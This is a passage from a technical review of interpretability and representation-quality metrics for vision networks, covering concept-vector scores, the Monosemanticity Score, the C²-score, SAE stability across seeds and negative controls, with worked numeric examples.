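Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, study post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which use concept vectors to classify pictures. Such a model takes the dot product of a picture's activations with each concept vector, then adds up the results using separate weights for each category. The model is supposed to be easy to explain because one can list the concepts that contributed most to a decision. Aysel and colleagues test these lists on photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts, such as "black throat".

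The global importance metric is the cosine between a concept's weights for the 200 species and the annotators' values for the same species, so 1 is a perfect match. Scores varied widely and many were negative, including −0.63 for "black eye colour". Versions of the metric that use the average concept values, with or without the weights, show the same problem.

The version based on weights can give a sensible model a low score. Classifiers of this kind normally decide by the differences between the categories' totals, so subtracting the same number from a concept's weight for every species changes the cosine but not the predictions. Suppose the annotators' values for three species are (1,1,0) and the weights are (1,1,−1). The cosine is 0.82. Subtracting 2 from every weight gives (−1,−1,−3), and the cosine falls to −0.43, although the two models make identical decisions. Training may keep the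 weights centred near zero, but the metric doesn't require this.

The existence metric ranks concepts by their contribution to a prediction (the concept's value times its weight) and reports what share of the top few are in the picture, according to its labels. The top concept was present in 49% of test pictures, and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", though the bird's throat is black. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top one was present 84% of the time. So the vectors often detect concepts that are present, and much of the error arises when the weights determine which ones matter.

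A concept can also matter because it is absent. If a species never has a white throat, its weight for "white throat" may be negative. A picture without a white throat may also have a negative value for that concept, making the product of the two positive. "White throat" would then correctly rank high as a reason for the decision, but the existence metric would count it as an error.

The location metric checks whether the model responds to a concept in the right place in the picture. The dataset marks the centres of 12 body parts, and Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the concepts to one body part each. They map where each concept vector responds, keep the most active area of the map, and check whether it contains the marked centre. For the top concept, it did so 13.3% of the time when they kept a twelfth of the picture and 59.0% of the time when they kept half. A region chosen at random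 would contain the centre about 8.3% and 50% of the time, so the maps are only slightly better than chance. Even that advantage may arise because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle.

The location metric can also be too lenient because it uses a single point. In one picture, the map for "grey leg" covered the whole bird, and a map that broad can include the leg without showing where it is. Aysel and colleagues present all three metrics as sanity checks and say they don't measure how useful the concepts are as an explanation.

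### Reverse probing

*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) reverses the usual probe, which predicts a concept from the activations. The method groups pictures with similar activations into clusters and trains a linear model to predict a picture's cluster from its labelled concepts. The quality of these predictions is used to estimate the mutual information between labels and clusters, or how much knowing a picture's labels reduces uncertainty about its cluster. A high value means that people could describe the clusters with the labelled concepts.

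This approach can recognise combinations of concepts. Suppose a set of 100 pictures has 25 each of red apples, green apples, red cars and green cars, and a cluster contains exactly the red apples. The cluster's IoU is only 25/50, or 0.5, with "red" and the same with "apple". But a linear model given both labels makes no mistakes, because the cluster contains exactly the pictures that have both. Together, the labels provide 0.81 bits of information about whether a picture belongs to the cluster, the maximum possible for a cluster of this size.

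Reverse probing also doesn't depend on the network's axes. Rotating the activations leaves the distances between pictures unchanged, so the clusters stay the same. The rotation that removed 80% of the concepts in Bau and colleagues' experiment would not change the score.

Laina and colleagues used their measure, reverse probing, to rank many networks trained without labels, and the ranking differed from the usual one by probe accuracy. The differences show that the two measures capture different things, but not which is closer to human understanding. Reverse probing can mislead. A network that only separates indoor pictures from outdoor ones produces two clusters that the labels describe perfectly, while a network that also separates dogs by ear shape produces clusters that are harder to predict if nobody labelled ears. The number of clusters also matters, because two clusters can carry at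 most one bit of information and 1,000 can carry about ten. And since the score is for the whole representation, it can't show whether any particular feature makes sense.

### The Monosemanticity Score

Labels are expensive, and the features in a sparse autoencoder often match none of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) therefore introduces the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

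They start with a large set of pictures and rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A judge model, usually DINOv2, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists is the similarity of the two pictures. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different pictures, and each pair has a weight equal to the product of its two activations:

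score = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ.

Here *a*ₙ is the rescaled activation for picture *n* and *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of pictures *n* and *m*. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which must be a mistake. With that formula, a feature that fired on only three of 50,000 pictures could score no more than about a billionth, yet the paper reports scores of up to 1.00 for features that rarely fire.

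Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 on three pictures from a large set and 0 on all the rest. Only the three pairs among these pictures have nonzero weight. The table compares three such features, using made-up similarities. The "stripes" feature fires on a zebra, a striped shirt and a tiger. The "white background" feature fires on catalogue photographs of a kettle, a shoe and a lamp, and the last feature fires on three photographs of the same mug.

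| Pair | Weight | Similarity: stripes | Similarity: white background | Similarity: same mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| First and third | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Second and third | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| **Score** | | **0.26** | **0.43** | **0.95** |

For stripes, the calculation is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1)/1.7 = 0.26. This feature is probably the most useful of the three for understanding a classifier, but it scores lowest because a zebra and a shirt have little in common apart from their stripes. The judge model compares whole pictures, so a concept that appears in varied surroundings tends to score lower. The mug feature scores highest even though it may only have memorised one object.

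Something like the mug probably occurs in practice. The highest score in each of Pach and colleagues' SAEs tended to rise with the number of entries, and reached 1.00 in all of the widest ones. An average cosine that rounds to 1.00 requires pictures that are almost copies of one another. The lowest scores tended to fall, down to −0.14, as one would expect if some entries fire on only a handful of pictures and their scores depend on which ones. The average score did not keep rising with width. For one type of SAE on CLIP's last layer, it rose from 0.16 to 0.23 as the number of entries quadrupled, then fell to 0.13 in the widest version. Anyone who reports only the best entry would miss this decline and conclude that wider is always better.

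Pach and colleagues' main finding is that SAE entries score far higher than the units of the original network. CLIP's own units averaged 0.0135 at every layer tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. The scores are probably this uniform because ordinary units are active to some degree on nearly every picture, so every pair has some weight and the score is close to the average similarity of two random pictures. It seems less likely that hundreds of units are all equally incoherent.

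The effect can be large. A unit might have a rescaled activation of 1 on 100 zebra pictures and 0.5 on 49,900 others. Pairs of zebras would then make up less than one part in 60,000 of the total weight, so the score would be about 0.01 even if the judge model gave those pairs a similarity of 0.8. If the activation on the other pictures were 0, the score would be 0.8. A person looking at the 100 top-activating images would see only zebras in both cases. SAEs therefore score higher partly because they are sparse. Consistent with this, Pach and colleagues got their highest average score, 0.37, from an SAE that keeps about one active entry per picture, compared with 0.07 when it keeps 50. The sparser SAE explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for the other.

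The scores also depend heavily on the judge model. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller version of CLIP, the average for the original units rose from 0.0135 to 0.48, because CLIP gives even unrelated pictures a fairly high similarity. SAE entries still scored higher, at around 0.6, but their lead looks modest. A score of 0.5 would be outstanding with DINOv2 but close to random with CLIP. Comparisons between pictures and text are especially risky for this reason. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language at the same layer, and attributes the gap to single-concept features being harder to learn for vision. That may be true, but a higher baseline similarity for text could produce the same gap.

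To validate the score, Pach and colleagues ran a study with 71 people on Mechanical Turk. Each of the 1,000 questions showed the 16 top-activating images of two features and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three answers decided each question. People preferred the feature with the higher score in 79% of cases. Agreement was only 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, but it rose steadily with the gap, reaching 93.5% according to the main text, or 100% according to the appendix, for gaps above 0.8.

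The overall rate at which people agreed with the score is probably higher than it would be for typical features, because Pach and colleagues chose the questions so that small and large gaps in score were about equally common. In their better SAEs, the scores average about 0.2 with a standard deviation of nearly 0.2, so two features picked at random would differ by roughly 0.2. At that gap, people agreed with the score about two times in three.

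The wording of the question also limits what the study can show. Participants were asked which pictures were more similar, which is close to what the judge model computes. They would presumably choose the three shots of the mug over the zebra, the shirt and the tiger, and so agree with the score. The study is good evidence that the score tracks visible similarity, but weaker evidence that it tracks whether a feature helps people understand a network.

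### The C²-score

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the concept-consistency score, or C²-score, which compares only the relevant parts of each picture. The paper's image classifier, also called FaCT, makes its decisions through the entries of an SAE and is designed so that researchers can calculate exactly how much each pixel contributed to an entry's activation. The C²-score combines these contributions with a judge model, again DINOv2.

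For each picture, the judge model produces a list of numbers for every pixel. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues average these lists, giving more weight to pixels that contributed more to the feature, so that the average describes what the feature responded to. For each pair of pictures, they take the cosine similarity between the two averages and weight it by the two activations, as in the Monosemanticity Score. They add up the results and subtract the score of a random concept, which has a random map of contributions on every picture.

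Suppose two pictures are each one-quarter stripes, with grass filling the rest of the first and street filling the rest of the second. The judge model represents each stripes pixel as (1,0,0), each grass pixel as (0,1,0) and each street pixel as (0,0,1). Averaged over the whole picture, these give (0.25,0.75,0) and (0.25,0,0.75), with a cosine of 0.1. If 80% of the feature's contributions come from the stripes, the weighted averages are (0.8,0.2,0) and (0.8,0,0.2), with a cosine of 0.94. A stripes feature can therefore get a high C²-score even when the pictures have nothing else in common. A "white background" feature would also score well if the judge model gives similar numbers to every blank wall.

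Parchami-Araghi and colleagues subtract a random concept's consistency because some methods look for concepts within one category at a time, and any two pictures of the same category are already similar. A random concept had a consistency of 0.0005 across the full set of pictures, but averaged 0.40 within a single category. Without the subtraction, a method that found meaningless concepts in pictures of goldfish would score well.

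However, the correction may be too large for concepts from a single category. They can score at most 0.60 after the subtraction, while concepts that span all categories can score almost 1. A single-category concept with a consistency of 0.70 ends up with 0.30, so it ranks below an all-category concept with a consistency of 0.35, which keeps its 0.35. FaCT's own concepts span categories, while some of the methods in the comparison use concepts from one category at a time.

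This score also treats rare features differently from the Monosemanticity Score. Each feature's activations add up to 1 over the pictures, but the sum over pairs leaves out each picture's match with itself. A feature that is equally active on *n* pictures can therefore reach at most 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.8 for five pictures and 0.9 for ten. This slightly penalises features that fire on a few near-duplicates. The researchers also drop features that fire on fewer than five pictures. For the rest, they use only the 5% of activating pictures with the strongest activations, or the top ten if that is more, so a feature that responds strongly to helmets and weakly to a hundred other things would look consistent.

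The human evidence on the C²-score comes from a study designed mainly to compare the interpretability of FaCT's concepts with that of ordinary units. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of features from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that most activated each feature. Afterwards, they compared each volunteer's ranking of features from a late layer with the ranking by C²-score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

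No volunteer's ranking correlated negatively with the score, which is encouraging, and asking about interpretability is closer to the real aim than asking about similarity. But the researchers divided the features among ten groups, so each volunteer rated only some of them, and correlations over short lists are noisy. The volunteers also found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than ordinary units, and the C²-score also separates the two, averaging 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for ordinary units in one comparison. If the rankings mixed both kinds, that difference alone could produce a positive correlation, even if the score were useless for choosing between two SAE entries. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a study designed for the C²-score could provide further insight.

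### The scores side by side

The table lists what each score needs, except any labels a researcher may need to train the concept vectors.

| Score | Labels needed | Judge model needed | What it rewards | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Regions for each concept | No | Many different concepts that match single units | Unlabelled concepts, and concepts spread over several units |
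| Hard accuracy | Concepts and object outlines | No | Vectors that detect an object on any background | Reliance on the wrong property of the object |
| Segmentation score | Object outlines | No | Responses inside the object | Whether the response identifies the object or only its material |
| Augmentation robustness | None, except outlines for replacing backgrounds | No | Vectors that ignore flips, noise and similar changes | Whether the vector detects anything at all |
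| Global importance | Concept values for each category | No | Weights that resemble the annotations | Which differences between weights affect decisions |
| Existence | Concepts in each picture | No | Explanations that list concepts in the picture | Concepts that matter because they are absent |
| Location | Centre of each part | No | Response maps that include the right point | How far the map extends beyond the part |
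| Reverse probing | Concepts in each picture | No | Clusters that labels can describe | Unlabelled distinctions, and the quality of single features |
| Monosemanticity Score | None | Yes | Sparse features whose pictures look alike as a whole | A shared detail in otherwise different pictures |
| C²-score | None | Yes | Features that respond to similar regions | Weak responses, and differences that the judge model ignores |

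## Why there is no reference target to check a score against

Published scores can conflict for the same network. Rotating a layer of AlexNet lowers its Network Dissection score but wouldn't change its reverse probing score. An accepted value for the layer's interpretability would show which score to believe, but none exists, for four reasons. A network can carry the same information along many different sets of axes, and it may use concepts that nobody has labelled. People also differ in which concepts they understand, and labels record what is in a picture, not what the network computed from it.

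### The same function on different axes

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account by the same team, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) designed the rotation experiment to test two possible explanations for why single units match concepts. One is that most directions in a layer match some concept, so the units are nothing special. The other is that training aligns the layer's axes with concepts. Earlier work had favoured the first explanation because random combinations of units had looked as meaningful as single ones. If the first explanation is right, the mixed units of the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original units did.

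After the full rotation, the layer's units matched 80% fewer concepts. The researchers also rotated the layer partway, and the count fell as the rotation grew. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both.

The next layer can undo the rotation, so none of this affects the network's decisions. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They reset the last three layers of an AlexNet and retrained them. Accuracy was 50.3% before the reset, and after retraining it was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% without rotation.

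So the interpretability that Network Dissection measures is not a property of the function that a network computes, and a reference target would have to specify which axes to use. One argument for using the network's own axes is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the units a role that random directions lack. But a researcher who looks for concept vectors in any direction would reply that the rotation changed the vectors' directions without removing any of them.

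Rotation doesn't change scores built on concept vectors, because the cosine between two vectors stays the same if both rotate together, but stretching does. In the earlier example with two striped and two plain pictures, the gap between the groups' centred cosines was 1.84. Suppose the second unit's activations were ten times larger and the next layer divided its weights for that unit by ten. The network would make exactly the same decisions, but the difference of means would change from (2,−1) to (2,−10) and the gap would fall to 1.19, with no reason to treat either gap as the correct one.

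Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that pictures alone can't reveal the right axes without further assumptions. The result concerns disentangled representations, in which each number tracks one independent way that pictures vary, such as an object's size or brightness. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, cite it as the reason that recent methods for learning such representations use at least a little supervision.

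Suppose size and brightness vary independently across a collection of pictures, and each follows a standard bell curve. Then the mixtures (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. A program that draws pictures from the mixtures can produce exactly the same collection as one that draws them from size and brightness, so it is impossible to tell from unlabelled pictures, however many there are, which pair is the real one.

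One way to choose between the original axes and their mixtures is to assume that each concept is usually inactive, which is the assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A picture with one active concept, (1,0), becomes (0.71,0.71) when written in terms of the mixtures, so training an SAE to use few active entries favours the original axes. This is reasonable if the concepts are sparse, but an SAE will return a dictionary even if they aren't, so the dictionary's sparsity is no evidence that it is the right one.

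### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Labels can also separate tied representations, but only for the concepts they cover. Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection, has 1,197 labels, including 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours. Units that respond to concepts without a label get low scores.

Workers' judgments of Network Dissection's labels provide some evidence that omissions matter. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, workers accepted 90% of the human-written descriptions of object units and 75% of the automatic labels. For texture units, they accepted 96% and 39%. People could evidently tell what the texture units responded to, so the problem lay in the automatic labels. The fifth layer had only 23 texture units, but the gap was also large in the third layer, which had 64 (83% and 42%). The missing words probably explain much of the gap, although the method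 may also have chosen the wrong label when a better one was available.

A list of labels can favour one network over another. Zhou and colleagues found more concepts in networks trained to recognise scenes than in networks trained on ImageNet, and they suggest this is because a scene contains many objects. The labels may contribute too. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a network trained on them could have separate units for several breeds. If Broden labels every breed "dog", those units together add only one concept to the score. Labels for breeds would raise the ImageNet networks' scores and might change the ranking.

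Adding labels is therefore worthwhile, but a longer list also makes it more likely that some label fits by accident, because Network Dissection gives each unit its best match from the whole list. Also, no list can include a concept that people have no word for. For example, a classifier might separate two species of gull by a relation between colours along the edge of the wing that no birdwatcher has noticed. A direction could represent that relation consistently and still not match any label on the list.

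### Interpretable to whom

Even if the list were complete, people would differ in which of its concepts they understood. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) note that when a medical prediction is explained, the concept "intraepithelial" may be essential for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. They therefore define the problem as learning a representation that lets a machine communicate with a specific person.

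Their mathematical framework is causal. Factors such as whether an animal is striped and what it is standing on cause a picture, and the network turns the picture into numbers. An intervention forces a factor to take a particular value, for instance by putting every animal on grass, whatever its usual habitat. One of the network's numbers is disentangled if it depends on a single factor, so that once that factor is fixed, no intervention on the others can change it.

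Suppose one number has these values, and all four kinds of picture are equally common:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Striped animal | 5 | 3 |
| Plain animal | 2 | 0 |

The number averages 4 for striped animals and 1 for plain ones, and in both cases forcing the background to be grass or sand moves the average by 1. If the background is fixed instead, adding or removing stripes moves the average by 1.5. The measure that Marconato and colleagues use takes the largest shift for each fixed value and averages these, which gives 1 when stripes are fixed and 1.5 when the background is fixed. One of these results would be zero if the number were disentangled. This number mostly tracks stripes but also depends on the background.

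Marconato and colleagues define alignment as a relation between the network's numbers and the concepts that a particular person uses. It is a stricter requirement than disentanglement, which they argue is not enough to make a concept interpretable. For example, a number that depends only on brightness is disentangled, even if it equals 3 for dark pictures, 1 for medium ones and 2 for bright ones. But someone who had seen only medium and bright pictures would conclude that higher means brighter, and would then misread the dark ones. The framework also allows for people whose own concepts are tangled. It covers concepts that vary independently, fall into independent groups, or influence one another freely.

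On this account, the quantity to be measured depends on the observer and their purpose as well as the network. Someone checking whether a skin-lesion classifier relies on printed timestamps needs a vector for "timestamp", but that vector doesn't help a patient who wants to know why a mole looks dangerous. There is therefore no single correct value for everyone, though there could still be one for each audience and purpose. A researcher could choose an audience, such as trained dermatologists, and measure what they understand.

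Labels collected in advance are a poor replacement for that measurement because, as Marconato and colleagues point out, a person may attach a different meaning to a familiar name.

### Labels describe pictures, not computations

A label can be correct and clear to everyone yet have nothing to do with how the network reached its decision. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) made this objection to tests of attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a decision. In some of these tests, researchers pasted an irrelevant object into a picture and expected a correct map to give it no weight. But if the network had learned to use the object, an accurate map would highlight it and fail the test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can strictly annotate the true explanation of a network's decision,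 because a network's logic may differ from a person's.

The argument, from 2019, applies to concept vectors, though it wasn't about them. A reference target made of concept labels could show that a layer contains information about stripes, but not what the classifier does with it.

Two representations with different contents can match the labels almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on data with three independent concepts. Each model predicted the labelled concepts and then, from those predictions alone, a category. One model restricted each concept's output to between 0 and 1, and the other did not. The two were almost equally accurate on both concepts and categories, but the correlations among each model's concept outputs were very different. Since the true concepts were independent, a correlation means that an output for one concept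 carries information about another.

To detect this leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose the oracle impurity score. They train a small network to predict every concept's label from each concept's output, and measure its success by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. Then they repeat the exercise with the true labels in place of the model's outputs. The score measures the difference between the two sets of results:

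impurity = (2/*k*) √(sum of squared differences),

where *k* is the number of concepts. Suppose "striped" and "spotted" are independent, so each true label predicts the other at 0.5. If the model's output for each concept predicts its own label perfectly but also predicts the other at 0.8, there are two differences of 0.3, and the impurity is 0.42. A model without leakage would score zero. Both have perfect accuracy.

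Unlike many measures of disentanglement, this one doesn't penalise a model for correlations that exist in the world. This is useful because certain attributes of bird species, for instance, tend to occur together. The measure also extracts more information from the labels than accuracy does. But it still describes the information in the outputs and can't show which parts of that information affect the choice of category.

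### Whether anyone can build a reference

Some researchers think the field lacks a reference only because it has never properly defined what to measure. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, proposes defining an explanation as a statistical quantity, such as the average change in a model's output when one of its inputs is disturbed. Suppose a model's "zebra" output is 2 × stripes + 1 × grass, where each input is 1 in half the pictures and 0 in the rest. Shuffling the stripes values among the pictures changes a picture's value half the time, and each change moves the output by 2, so the importance of stripes is 1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for grass. These values are exact, so an estimate of 0.97 for stripes is nearly right and an estimate of 0.2 is wrong.

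Researchers could then build simulated cases with known answers, test every method on them and attach confidence intervals to the results. Ghidini argues that this would remove the need for human studies, at least if a good explanation is one that estimates the defined quantity correctly. Haufe and colleagues (2026) also call for researchers to build explanation methods for a known truth and test them against it.

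Zhang and colleagues do something similar. They deny that people can annotate a true explanation, but they use a calculated one, the Shapley value. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel is added to different subsets of the other pixels. There are far too many subsets to evaluate, so they estimate the value from a sample.

A calculated reference is correct by definition, so a method that can't recover it is faulty. But the defined quantity may not be the one people care about. For example, every mixed unit in the rotated AlexNet has an exact importance in Ghidini's sense, even though most of those units match no concept. Ghidini concedes that a good explanation might instead be a useful one, and that measuring usefulness is harder and may involve people.

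Other researchers start from usefulness. Klindt and colleagues use human performance on a task as their working definition of interpretability, so the reference is measured by experiment. Ghidini objects to human assessment because people reject explanations that don't match their expectations. If a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs, they will approve a map that highlights the animal, even if the classifier relies on something else. This objection is serious whenever people judge whether an explanation looks right. It is much weaker when they have to predict which new pictures will activate a feature, because the network's response determines the correct answer. The result still depends on the people and the task, but Marconato and colleagues would say that interpretability does too.

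The right reference depends on what someone uses a score to claim. Constructed cases are enough to show that a vector sometimes fails to recover a particular concept, and they may show that it usually succeeds. Showing that people can understand the vector requires testing it on people.

### What happens when a reference exists

Some scores that researchers also describe as measuring representation quality are much easier to check. They predict how accurately a simple classifier could perform a new task using a network's activations. Researchers can check this prediction by training the classifier and counting its mistakes.

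RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues introduced, is one of these. It needs no labels, and it estimates how many directions the activations make substantial use of. The calculation begins with the singular values, which measure how far the activations extend along a set of perpendicular directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to direction *i*,

RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Two directions with equal shares give a RankMe of 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, RankMe is 1.38, because the second direction contributes little. People use RankMe in the hope that a network with a higher value has kept more useful information.

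Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared RankMe and six other label-free scores with the measured accuracy of 260 vision networks. They measured accuracy with a linear classifier and also with a nearest-neighbour one, which gives each test picture the label of the most similar training picture. Then they split the networks by how they were trained. There were 209 supervised networks, which learned from labelled pictures, and 32 self-supervised ones, which learned without labels. (The other 19 combined the two.)

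The table gives two of the rank correlations with nearest-neighbour accuracy. Self-Cluster measures how tightly the activations bunch together, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to describe a position among them. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

| Score and dataset | Self-supervised networks | Supervised networks |
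|---|---|---|
| Self-Cluster, CIFAR-100 | −0.93 | −0.45 |
| Intrinsic dimension, EuroSAT | 0.52 | −0.36 |

On CIFAR-100, less bunching goes with higher accuracy in both groups, but the relationship is far stronger for the self-supervised networks. On EuroSAT, the correlation between intrinsic dimension and accuracy is −0.25 over all 260 networks, but its sign is reversed among the self-supervised ones. Someone who saw only the overall figure would choose networks with a low intrinsic dimension, which tend to be the worse ones among self-supervised networks. The reversal needs confirmation, since it rests on 32 networks, and with the linear classifier neither group's correlation is statistically significant. But intrinsic dimension was the most reliable of the seven scores overall, so a score that is reliable in general may not be reliable for a particular group.

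Combining networks from different architecture families in one correlation can also hide a relationship. RankMe's correlation with linear accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 0.24 across all the networks, but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four architecture families.

Even a reference such as linear accuracy can mislead. The condition number, which compares the largest singular value with the smallest, had a correlation of 0.33 with linear accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 0.04 with nearest-neighbour accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues explain that the condition number affects the formula they used to fit the linear classifier, so it predicted how well the fitting would go rather than how good the representation was.

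All of these problems arose with a reference that is objective, easy to obtain and available for hundreds of networks. Interpretability scores can usually be checked against only one user study, which covers a few features from one or two networks. If people agree with a score on SAE entries from CLIP, that supports using it on similar entries, but it is much weaker support for using it on the units of a supervised ResNet or for comparing those units with the SAE entries.

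## Repeatability and negative controls

Repeatability checks and negative controls are the easiest tests of a representation-quality score to run, because they need no volunteers or specially made pictures. Repeatability comes first because a score that varies widely between runs could drop on shuffled labels by chance.

### Repeating the measurement

Scoring the same concept vectors on new images takes the least compute. Relearning the vectors from new images takes a little more, and retraining an SAE from another random seed takes the most. The spread of the results matters only relative to the difference being reported. Suppose network A scores 0.42 and network B scores 0.38, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so a lead of 0.04 could easily be chance. Averaging five runs per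 network reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.019, which makes the same lead worth following up.

Repeating the measurement at a different layer is unlike other repeats, because a score should vary between layers that represent different things. But if a researcher has presented a ranking of two networks as a fact about the networks as a whole, it is a warning sign when that ranking reverses between neighbouring layers.

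In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) measured how the stability of concept vectors changes as the number of images grows. They wanted to know whether generated images could replace photographs of a concept. They collected 50 to 120 photographs for each of 41 concepts, such as "striped" and "cast iron", and made 200 images per concept with each of three generators. For increasing values of *u*, they drew two non-overlapping sets of *u* images, learned a concept vector from each, and took the cosine between the vectors.

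The cosine should rise towards 1 as the number of pictures per vector, *u*, increases. For a difference of means, and ignoring noise from the pictures without the concept, the cosine is roughly 1/(1 + *c*/*u*), where *c* is larger for more varied pictures. If ten pictures per vector give a cosine of 0.5, forty should give 0.8 and a hundred 0.91. A vector fails if the cosine is still low at the number of pictures the researcher uses.

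The test can also make a meaningless vector look stable. If both vectors use the same *n* pictures as examples without the concept, they share whatever is peculiar to those pictures. For a "concept" made of *u* randomly chosen pictures, the expected cosine is about *u*/(*u* + *n*), which is 0.5 when the sets are the same size and rises as *u* grows. Astolfi and colleagues appear to use a single set of pictures without the concept. This would raise the curves for both photographs and generated pictures, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between them much, but a curve for random pictures would show how much of the stability comes from reusing that set.

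At every size, the generated pictures gave more stable vectors than the photographs, but not better ones. Their average cosine with the vectors from photographs was only 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. The generated pictures of a concept were also more alike than the photographs, with a CLIP similarity of 0.86 to 0.91 compared with 0.74. Astolfi and colleagues conclude that the generators may miss much of the variety in real examples. Similarly, a hundred close-ups of the same zebra would give a very stable vector for "striped", but that vector might fail on striped shirts.

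### How much SAEs change between seeds

To compare dictionaries from two training runs, *Archetypal SAE* matches their vectors one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible, and calls that average the stability. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the stability was around 0.5 over four runs that differed only in their random seed. The paper interprets this as roughly half the concepts returning and unrelated ones replacing the rest. But the average would also be 0.5 if every matched pair had a cosine of 0.5, and then no concept would return intact. Researchers should therefore also report the distribution of cosines across matches. Even random vectors score above zero, because each has many candidates to match. With 10,000 random vectors in 384 dimensions, the best candidate for a given vector has a cosine of about 0.2.

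The archetypal design, which builds its concept vectors from real activations, appeared to solve the problem of instability between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) argue that its stability came from the experimental setup. All the archetypal runs started from the same dictionary, made by clustering the activations, so they agreed perfectly before training began. The ordinary SAEs started from different random dictionaries.

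Brzozowski and Chung trained both designs from random starts on a small language model and tracked the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between each vector and its nearest counterpart in the other run. After 50 million tokens, the distance was about 0.17 for the ordinary TopK SAE and 0.35 for the archetypal one, so the archetypal design had no advantage in that setting. Brzozowski and Chung have also proposed a rival remedy, and results for a language model may not carry over to DINOv2. Their main objection still holds, because runs that share a starting dictionary can't show that training reaches the same concepts from different starting points.

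They also found that the cluster centres for DINOv2 have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.298, which falls to about zero after centring. Without centring, two dictionaries that stay close to the data will look similar even if their concepts differ.

An average score can be highly repeatable even when the concept vectors are arbitrary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a language model with three seeds. The SAEs explained a 0.852 share of the variance, with a standard deviation of 0.001. When they fixed the concept vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE, the share fell to 0.430, but the standard deviation rounded to zero.

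### Negative controls and what they rule out

Each negative control removes one thing that a valid score should depend on. If the score stays close to its original value, it fails.

| Control | How to run it | False explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled concept labels | Assign the labels to images at random, then relearn and rescore the vectors | The vectors fit accidents in a small sample |
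| Shuffled images | Keep a feature's activations, but assign them to images at random | The judge model rates any two images as similar |
| Random directions | Replace the learned vectors with random ones | Almost any direction in the layer would score as well |
| Untrained network | Give the network random weights and repeat every step | The score comes from the images or the network's design, and training adds nothing |

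The first two controls use stored activations, so they take little time. The labels must be shuffled before the vectors are learned, because a vector can fit meaningless labels, as in the four-picture example. Shuffling doesn't expose a "horse" vector that detects grass, because it breaks the label's link to both the horse and the grass, so the score falls whichever one the vector detects.

Shuffled images are most useful for scores that rely on a judge model, such as the Monosemanticity Score, because they show how high unrelated images score with that judge.

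Random directions score higher than ordinary probes on augmentation robustness, so including them as a control would have exposed that score's weakness. But some ways of drawing random directions make a harder test than others. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and a fair control should match that pattern. When Korznikov and colleagues drew their fixed concept vectors from a distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations, the share of variance explained rose from 0.430 to 0.570. If a score picks the best of 10,000 learned vectors for each concept, the control should also pick the best of 10,000 random ones.

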